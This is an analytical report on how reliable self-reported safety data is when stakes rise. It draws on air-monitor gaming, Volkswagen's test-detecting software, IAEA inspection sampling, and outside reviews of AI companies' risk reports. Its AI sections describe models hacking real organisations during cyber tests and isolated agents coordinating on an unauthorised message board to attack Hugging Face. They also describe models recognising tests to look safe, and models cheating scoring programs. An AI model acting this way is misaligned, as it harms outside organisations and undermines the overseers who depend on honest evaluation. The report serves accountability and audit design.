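Weather and traffic don't run on a six-day cycle, which makes an innocent explanation unlikely. Zou also found no gap around stations that measured every day. When stations on the six-day schedule closed, the gap in their area disappeared, even though the official calendar still marked the same days for monitoring elsewhere. The satellite he used passed over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measured the whole column of air rather than the air at street level. These limitations make his estimates less precise, but they shouldn't make every sixth day look cleaner.

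The air really was cleaner on monitored days, so each measurement could be accurate even though the published record made the year look better than it was. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. Many of them issue warnings on bad days that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But the schedule accounted for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data, so most of the gap must have come from something else. Factories may have cut production for a day. The gap tended to be large in counties with many makers of wood products, a polluting industry whose plants often run below capacity.

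*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) suggests that officials' personal ambition matters too. It examines Chinese cities that gave contracts to the outside firms running their air quality stations. A city's pollution figures dropped around the time it signed such a contract. After a reform of the monitoring system, these contracts became more common under officials young enough to be promoted, who had more to gain from a good record. The reform had no effect under officials aged 58 or older.

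The Danish tax experiment is the main evidence on the other side. A higher tax rate makes each hidden krone worth more, so if bias grows with private stakes, evasion should rise with the rate. Reported incomes tend to cluster around the levels at which the rate jumps, because each krone declared beyond them is taxed more heavily. Kleven and colleagues compared this clustering before and after the audits, and any that the audits removed pointed to evasion. Evasion on self-reported income did rise with the rate, but only slightly. One possible reason is that penalties for tax evasion usually depend on the amount of tax evaded, so a higher rate raises the penalty as well as the gain. The tax rate could have a stronger effect on evasion where penalties are fixed or capped.

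In both Chicago and the American counties, the bias was concentrated among those whose honest result would have put them at or over a threshold. A company's total financial interest in its reports may therefore be a poor guide to which reports are false. A developer may have much more to hide about a model close to a danger threshold than about a more valuable model that is nowhere near one.

### Checks that people can see coming

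In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment attached to their exhausts. All three models were certified as meeting the American limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that on the road one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit, but emitted about ten times the limit on a hilly rural route.

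The two dirtiest cars had also gone through the standard laboratory test, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, below the limit of about 0.043. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the second car averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, about 16 times its laboratory result.

Both cars were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed after the scandal broke. The company had installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

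The laboratory belonged to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. An independent body had tested these cars competently and still wrongly passed them, because the cars responded to the test itself. Manufacturers' tests of cars already on the road also missed the problem, as did the EPA's own checks on a few dozen cars a year. The engineers from West Virginia were no more independent than the regulators. They succeeded because they measured the cars in conditions that Volkswagen's programmers had not prepared for.

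They weren't looking for fraud either. Their client was the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict limits, according to a timeline by the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's funding at about $69,000, roughly a third of what they had first proposed. The study uncovered years of deception of two regulators by a company that stood to lose billions.

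The university had found the discrepancy but couldn't make Volkswagen explain it. The final report came out in May 2014, without the manufacturers' names and with a warning against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. It admitted to the software only in September 2015, after the EPA and the Californian regulator had investigated further and demanded an explanation, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts.

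Volkswagen had a great deal to gain, but a single company's case can't show whether it would have reported more honestly with less to gain. The third car, from another manufacturer, is slight evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always lead to the same result. But the problem went well beyond Volkswagen. ICCT (2014) combined the American data with European tests, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, and found that emissions on the road averaged about seven times the European limit. A manufacturer can get a flattering laboratory result without illegal software by designing the car around the test.

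Measuring air pollution twice as often appears to remove most of the bias. At stations that measured one day in three instead of one in six, Zou found a gap between monitored and unmonitored days of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Zou still found signs of gaming at stations on the three-day schedule if they were far from any station that measured daily. The EPA estimated in 1993 that measuring every day cost about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. The EPA could also have kept the same number of monitored days and stopped publishing the dates, though that system would have been more complicated to run.

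Frequent measurement works only if the equipment stays on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors showed a suspicious pattern of shutting down when pollution was likely to be high. They found clusters of monitors that did in 14 metropolitan areas. The checker's independence also matters. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

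### Danger to others

None of this research varies the public stakes while holding the private stakes constant. In Zou's data the two rise together, because dirtier air does more harm to a county's residents and also makes the county more likely to be penalised. One of his side tests partly separates them. More than 800 American stations measure hazardous air pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but no legal standard applies to their readings. These pollutants can be dangerous, yet Zou found no gap between monitored and unmonitored days around those stations. People seem to have reduced pollution on monitored days when a bad reading could lead to a penalty, not simply because the pollution was harmful.

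If that holds more widely, reports about very dangerous things become unreliable when admitting the danger is also expensive, not just because the danger is great.

Many regulators decide whom to audit by size rather than by the danger to others or the temptation to misreport. American companies with a public float below $75 million were already exempt from the audit of internal controls when, in 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, extended the exemption to most companies with annual revenue below $100 million. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, later updated) explains the change.

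These exemptions exist because of cost. Larger companies spend more on complying with the act, but GAO found that the burden is heavier for smaller ones in proportion to their size. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, reached the same conclusion about the audit itself and saw it as some support for the exemption. They added that this doesn't prove the audit costs small companies more than it is worth, and later estimates by Ge and colleagues suggest that it may well be worth the cost.

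Company size also limits what these studies can show about high stakes. The largest listed companies must all have their controls audited, so nobody can observe how they would report without that audit. Ge and colleagues estimated misreporting among companies with relatively few outside investors to mislead. Without the audit, large companies might misreport more, because more money depends on their reports, or less, because more analysts and journalists read them.

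For financial reports, a company's size is at least a reasonable proxy for the public stakes. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a false report from a small company usually does limited damage. Size is a poor proxy for physical danger, because a small chemical plant or laboratory can harm far more people than its revenue would suggest. An exemption based on revenue would exempt it while still requiring audits of large retailers, which may have few materials that could explode or spread disease.

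Air pollution rules come closer to matching scrutiny to danger. The EPA often places stations that sample more frequently in areas with higher pollution, where a misleading record could do more harm. Such a rule requires someone to measure the danger before deciding how closely to check it, and for air quality, a satellite or a neighbouring station can help. Where only the company knows how dangerous its product is, it can reduce scrutiny by understating the danger, as Boeing did with the flight control software of the 737 MAX.

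## What have outside checks of AI companies' own safety reports found?

The fullest record of outside checks on an AI company's safety reports comes from the nonprofit METR. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of risk assessments that Anthropic had written about its own models. METR usually judged that Anthropic had reached a reasonable conclusion but had argued for parts of it poorly.

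The series began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which estimated the risk that the company's models would act against human intentions on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. The report rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR agreed with the risk rating but pointed out that reviewing a developer's argument is different from building an independent case. A reviewer who starts from the company's argument may miss a danger that the company also missed.

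| Review published | Subject | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full drafts, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, other private material, answers to over two dozen questions | Evidence mostly clear, but some parts needed more analysis |
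| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Some private material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the models covered by the August report | The internal version of the report only | Agreed that the risk was low, but questioned the method |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the July models | The private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold |

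The May review was the harshest. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative when it summarised the results.

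METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of what had emerged since the model's release, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

A weak argument for a true conclusion is still a problem, because the company may use the same argument when the conclusion is false. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a staff survey clears 95% of the safe models and 90% of the dangerous ones. A model that the survey clears still has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous, so the company has learned almost nothing from the survey. If the survey cleared only 10% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to 0.6%. The company would report the same reassuring result in both cases, so readers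 would need to know how the survey worked to tell them apart.

METR's criticism led to revisions, but they did not always improve the argument. Anthropic changed its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 between February and March, and METR reviewed both versions. Anthropic also planned changes to the section on automated research in its Risk Report. After considering these, METR wrote in an updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report still didn't adequately support its conclusion.

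One of METR's objections in May was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for this risk, perhaps partly because of METR's criticism. Partial acceleration then became their main disagreement.

### A factor of just under two

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

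METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

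Anthropic could defend the public sentence, since its best estimate was below its warning threshold of a doubling. But the sentence left out the doubt about whether the company had already reached that threshold. The August wording fits the pattern from the Chicago schools and the American counties, where bias clustered near a threshold, although it is only one sentence in a long report.

METR's later measurements don't prove that Anthropic was wrong. Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR said the true acceleration could easily be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. That range includes values well below and well above Anthropic's threshold.

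Access still changed the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that a recent Anthropic system card gave the acceleration as about 1.7, and that including more of the company's unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. He also reports that before they began, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, specialists who follow the field closely had underestimated it from public information.

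Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may be exaggerating, but both figures could be right. If half the time on a project goes on people's own work and half on waiting for experiments, making the people 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.85 times as fast. A company could honestly publish either figure, and the two would give readers very different impressions of the risk.

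METR's report has limits as evidence too. Anthropic withheld some information from METR because it was too sensitive, then redacted much of the roughly 100 pages that METR submitted. METR had even less access for its earlier review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for which the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

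### Testing the safeguards instead of reading about them

An outsider can't establish whether safeguards work just by reading a risk report, however closely. Anthropic's August report describes at length how the company monitors its models when staff use them internally. If that monitoring fails to catch what it should, a reviewer who sees only the description probably won't notice.

METR has directly tested two companies' systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also spent three weeks and found new vulnerabilities.

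These findings show that skilled outsiders could find weaknesses within weeks that the companies' own staff had missed. They don't show that either company had misdescribed its monitoring, since most security systems have holes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the exercise at Anthropic began because a staff member proposed it. A complacent team would be less likely to invite someone to attack its work.

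### What incidents brought to light

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during each test.

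Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's automated search of transcripts missed an incident. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explained that it had relied on an automated search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

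Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic had corrected its own report before METR read the missing transcripts because it expected to show its records to an outsider, much as Danish taxpayers declared more income when they expected an audit. But the reassurance about the 481 million transcripts rests largely on a review by Anthropic's own model.

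In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its findings in August, and Anthropic released its own analysis in October alongside another independent report.

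The institute's result also complicated Anthropic's explanation of the earlier break-ins. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic who complains that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. In the institute's test, the internet connection was deliberate, so a misconfiguration could not explain the result. However, the testers had turned off the safeguards used on Anthropic's public models, so the result is a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour.

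These cases also show how much a safety statistic depends on its denominator. Four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts sounds far less alarming than nine in 43 runs, but most of the transcripts came from tasks that gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone, whereas all 43 runs involved a hacking task with a working internet connection. A company could publish the first figure without saying anything false, so an auditor would ask how many of the transcripts gave the model a real chance to misbehave.

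In a larger incident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, so it could not have reported the incident during those four days, however honest it was.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as an investigation by METR. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers. Securing the answers better would not remove that motive.

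### Biological and chemical weapons

Outsiders seem to have checked less of what developers claim about biological and chemical weapons, where a false reassurance could do the most harm. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has done a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report. But Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the private evidence behind its judgment that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to make novel weapons. Much of that evidence was subjective, and Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than it had been about earlier models.

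Anthropic also investigated its own failure to run its biological-weapon filters on contractors' conversations, which it took eleven months to notice. The failure affected 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search them for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave.

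Staff read those 62 transcripts and 30 from red-teaming exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search was reasonable, and Anthropic volunteered the results. But how reliable it was depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, so an auditor would want to read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. Anthropic also acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

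### Honest numbers that mislead

Some indicators would be weak even if every company reported them honestly, mainly because models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic concedes in its August report that this may happen more often than the company believes.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of the tests meant to imitate them and behaves perfectly in those tests. The developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2% and report it in good faith. Running ten times as many tests would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. An auditor who repeats the developer's tests will also get 2% and be misled, as California's regulator was when it tested Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory. To do better, the auditor needs tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or records of real use.

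Models can also cheat, for example by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Neither way of scoring is obviously correct. Counting a cheated task as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done if it had tried to solve the task as intended. The high figure is about 25 times the low one, and both are genuine measurements, so a developer could cite the low figure to stay below a danger threshold or the high one to impress customers. Being independent didn't help METR narrow the range, but by publishing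 it, METR at least showed readers how uncertain the measurement was.

Readers often can't tell what a published score means. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the biological risk tests in developers' model cards, an older name for system cards. Automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that outsiders could clearly interpret the results of only these tests, because example questions were usually available. Developers had published too little about the other types to show what their scores meant. Some of those tests are closer to real laboratory work, so the tests that are easiest to check may be the least informative about the danger.

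Anthropic has made similar criticisms of the field's tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company wrote in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Small choices, such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question, can change a result. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but fail the people who most need help. Anthropic also warned that single-question tests miss users who extract dangerous information gradually over a long conversation.

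### Scoring companies from what they publish

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used only public documents to score 16 companies on eight safety commitments the companies had made to the American government in 2023. They divided the commitments into specific criteria and gave credit for each one a company had publicly disclosed meeting. The average company scored just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

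A company that scored zero may have had excellent security but said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company could also score well by describing safeguards it didn't have, because the researchers couldn't check its claims.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed some of the criteria and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's models are far from the most capable, so a high score doesn't mean that outsiders can see much of what happens where the risks are greatest.

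The G7 group of wealthy democracies has a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has published companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code. The common format makes the answers easier to compare, and critics can hold companies to any specific claims they put on record. But the OECD does not verify these self-reported answers.

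### Error, complacency or deception

Outsiders have found clear honest errors, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as negative. The overlooked transcripts were probably an honest error too, since Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and then searched far more widely than before. Detecting these mistakes didn't require great expertise, but it did require looking at the underlying records.

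There is also some evidence of complacency. Anthropic relied on a small staff survey that was unlikely to reveal a problem, and it overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A broader accusation comes from David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches and resigned in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lies deeper than specific rules. Robinson is only one witness, but he knows how such reports are written, and he complained of a careless culture rather than of lies.

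None of these checks has shown that a company knowingly published a false safety report. The August sentence about a factor of two comes closest, because Anthropic expressed more doubt in private than in public. Yet Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the discrepancy, which would be odd for a company trying to deceive. But most of the reviews were poorly suited to catching a lie. METR worked largely from documents and data that Anthropic had selected, and a company that wanted to deceive could have prepared those to mislead too.

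The companies that have allowed these checks may also be more honest than the rest. METR lists 22 assessments on its website and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The three without company involvement all covered models that outsiders can download and test, made by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR's pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026 went somewhat further, because the companies could not veto the joint report, but METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

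No study has yet tested whether AI companies' reports become less reliable as the stakes rise. Outsiders have checked too few reports, and most of the detailed reviews concern a single company. The incidents can't answer the question either, since they came to light because something had gone wrong. A proper test would compare many public claims from several developers, some close to a danger threshold and others far from it, with the company's private estimate or an auditor's measurement for each. If the published figures were consistently more favourable than the private ones near the thresholds, and accurate elsewhere, that would be good evidence of bias. METR has made that comparison for one estimate at one company.

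## How can the amount of checking be matched to the stakes?

METR examined Anthropic much more closely in some of its reviews than in others. An auditor can match the amount of checking to the stakes by varying at least five things. The most obvious is sample size, the number of records, models or sites to examine. The second is how closely the auditor examines each one, from reading a summary to attacking the safeguards. The third is how often audits happen, which matters because a company can change its practices the day after one. The fourth is how independent the auditor is of the company. The fifth is the burden of proof, which can shift so that the company has to show its claim is true instead of the auditor having to show it is false.

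Strength in one aspect of an audit doesn't always make up for weakness in another. Reading ten times as many summaries won't reveal what the summaries leave out, and a completely independent auditor who comes once every five years will miss most of what happens between visits. Accountants, nuclear inspectors and safety engineers have each turned some of these choices about how to audit into rules.

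### The financial auditor's risk model

Financial auditors begin by deciding how often they are willing to give a wrong all-clear. They call this audit risk, the chance that they approve accounts containing a serious error, and they split it into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts would contain a serious error if nobody checked them. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks would miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would then miss it too. Auditors can only estimate the inherent and control risks, but they can reduce detection risk by doing more work.

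Suppose an auditor assumes the worst about the accounts, so inherent risk is 1, and thinks the company's controls catch half of all serious errors, so control risk is 0.5. To keep audit risk at 5%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 10%, which means missing one error in ten. If the acceptable audit risk drops to 1%, detection risk can be no more than 2%, or one error in fifty.

In this formula, higher private stakes raise inherent risk by adding pressure to report a pass, while higher public stakes lower the acceptable audit risk because a false report would do more harm. If pressure doubles inherent risk from 0.5 to 1 and the acceptable audit risk falls from 5% to 1%, the permitted detection risk falls from 20% to 2%.

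The formula is only as accurate as the auditor's estimates. If the company's controls catch nothing, an auditor who aimed for an audit risk of 5% has an actual risk of 10%. Multiplying the risks also assumes that the auditor's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on why the company missed it. That assumption fails when the company and the auditor rely on the same flawed test. If an AI model recognises that test, for example, the auditor's detection risk could be close to 100% for the errors the company missed. Many auditors rate these risks as high, medium or low and treat the formula as a guide.

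### How nuclear inspectors decide what to check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs one of the oldest systems for checking self-reports in proportion to the stakes. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare all their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors verify the declarations through checks known as safeguards.

The IAEA measures the stakes in significant quantities. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is that isotope. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it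 in a weapon.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA has traditionally based the frequency of inspections on timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Time to convert it into weapon parts | Traditional timeliness goal |
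|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are stricter where the danger is greater, but they don't fully match it. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before the goal's deadline for detecting the diversion.

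### How many containers to open

Inspectors rarely measure everything. They take a random sample large enough that they would probably find at least one falsified item if a significant quantity were missing. The number of items to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the total number of items, β is the chance of missing the diversion that the agency is willing to accept, and d is the number of items a state would have to falsify to get a significant quantity. If inspectors check a fraction n/N of the items, they miss any particular falsified item with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all d of them with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β gives the formula.

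Suppose a store holds 100 containers and the agency accepts a 10% chance of missing a diversion. If each container holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, a state has to empty ten of them to get 8 kg, and inspectors need to check 21. If each holds 4 kg, a state has to empty only two, and inspectors need to check 69. The agency commonly uses three levels of verification, which would require the following samples from the same store.

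| Verification level | Intended chance of detection | Checks if a diversion needs 10 containers | Checks if it needs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 3 | 11 |
| Medium | 50% | 7 | 30 |
| High | 90% | 21 | 69 |

The formula slightly overstates how many items inspectors need to check, by at most three in the cases that matter for safeguards, according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*. More seriously, it assumes inspectors recognise every falsified item they check. If they recognise only half, and a diversion requires falsifying two containers, they have a 25% chance of missing it even if they check all 100.

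An audit can combine a quick test of many items with a precise test of a few. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding about 20 kg of uranium. To have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg, inspectors apply a quick test to 470 containers. This test can detect an empty container but not one missing a fifth of its uranium. However, a state that took only a fifth from each would have to tamper with 375 containers instead of 75, so inspectors need to measure only 96 precisely.

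Safety claims about AI often lack this property. A single test result may disprove a claim that a model has no dangerous capability. If a company can hide that result by falsifying one item, d is 1, and an auditor has to check 90 of 100 items for a 90% chance of finding the falsified one.

### The burden of proof and other limits

Some nuclear plants handle plutonium as powder or liquid, so inspectors have to measure it instead of counting items. Measurements are never perfect, so the measured amount rarely matches the plant's records exactly, and inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall is suspicious. The IAEA usually sets the limit so that a plant with nothing missing would trigger an alarm only about 1% of the time.

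Suppose the measurement error at a plant has a standard deviation of 4 kg. Under the 1% rule, a plant that had lost 8 kg of plutonium would escape detection 63% of the time. The agency could reverse the burden of proof by setting the limit on measured shortfalls so low that a plant missing 8 kg would pass only 1% of the time, but then 63% of honest plants would fail. If the agency instead keeps the original rule and halves the measurement error, the chance of escape falls to about 5%. Better measurement helps both the public and honest plants, while reversing the burden of proof shifts the harm of poor measurement from the public to honest plants.

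The IAEA's agreements with states also limit how much it can inspect. A facility with very little nuclear material gets at most one routine inspection a year. At plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the maximum routine inspection time grows with the square root of the amount of material. A plant with 900 kg of plutonium can receive up to 900 person-days of routine inspection a year, and one with four times as much can receive up to 1,800.

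The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 2024 the agency could draw conclusions only about material in selected facilities in those states. Some of the countries with the most plutonium therefore face the lightest checks. This makes some sense because the treaty aims to prevent more countries from getting weapons, but it also reflects the five states' power to refuse inspections.

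### What Iraq left off the list

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had regularly inspected its declared material and found none missing. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors visited, but routine inspections gave them access only to agreed points in the declared facilities.

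Larger samples would not have helped. The formula can give inspectors a 90% chance of finding a diversion among the 100 containers on a list, but it gives them no chance of finding a container that isn't on the list. An auditor who samples from a developer's own list of models or tests would likewise miss any that the developer left off.

In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary extra agreement. States that accept it report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines. Inspectors can visit more places, often at short notice, and take environmental samples, such as swabs that pick up traces of uranium. Under the protocol, they may not verify all this extra information mechanically, so they choose where to look. The agency also analyses how a state could obtain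 weapons material, including through undeclared sites.

If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in a country, it can reduce some of its routine checks at declared facilities. It first reached this broader conclusion about a state in 1999. States that allow wider access can therefore get fewer routine checks in return, and inspectors can spend less time recounting material they have little reason to doubt. However, finding no sign of a secret programme does not prove that none exists.

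### Who should do the checking

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as the emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant. It requires a more independent assessor when the danger is greater. The standard sets four safety integrity levels. A system that acts only when needed must fail less than once in 10 demands at level 1, and less than once in 10,000 at level 4.

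Someone independent has to assess whether the system is safe. The minimum degree of independence depends on the possible consequences for work on the plant as a whole, and on the integrity level for the design of the safety system. The two scales follow the same pattern, but a system can rank differently on each.

| Possible consequences | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
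|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | A person who did not do the work |
| Serious permanent injury or one death | 2 | Such a person, or a separate department |
| Several deaths | 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | A separate organisation |

Where the table offers a choice, the standard favours the more independent assessor if the design is complex, the technology is new or the company has little experience with similar systems. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. The logic of IEC 61508 implies that a separate organisation should assess any claim that could lead to very many deaths if it were false, though the standard was not written for judgments about what an AI model can do. AI companies' own staff currently make most of those judgments.

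The standard sensibly doesn't require an outside organisation to check every minor device. But its levels are engineers' judgments of what is reasonable, and they don't show how many more errors an outside organisation would find than a separate department. An outside organisation can also depend on the company for its income, a weakness that the experiment with auditors in Gujarat exposed.

### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

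Companies can predict when they won't be inspected if the inspection rule is fixed, as they could with the six-day schedule for American air monitors. Mathematicians began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control treaties, using what they called inspection games.

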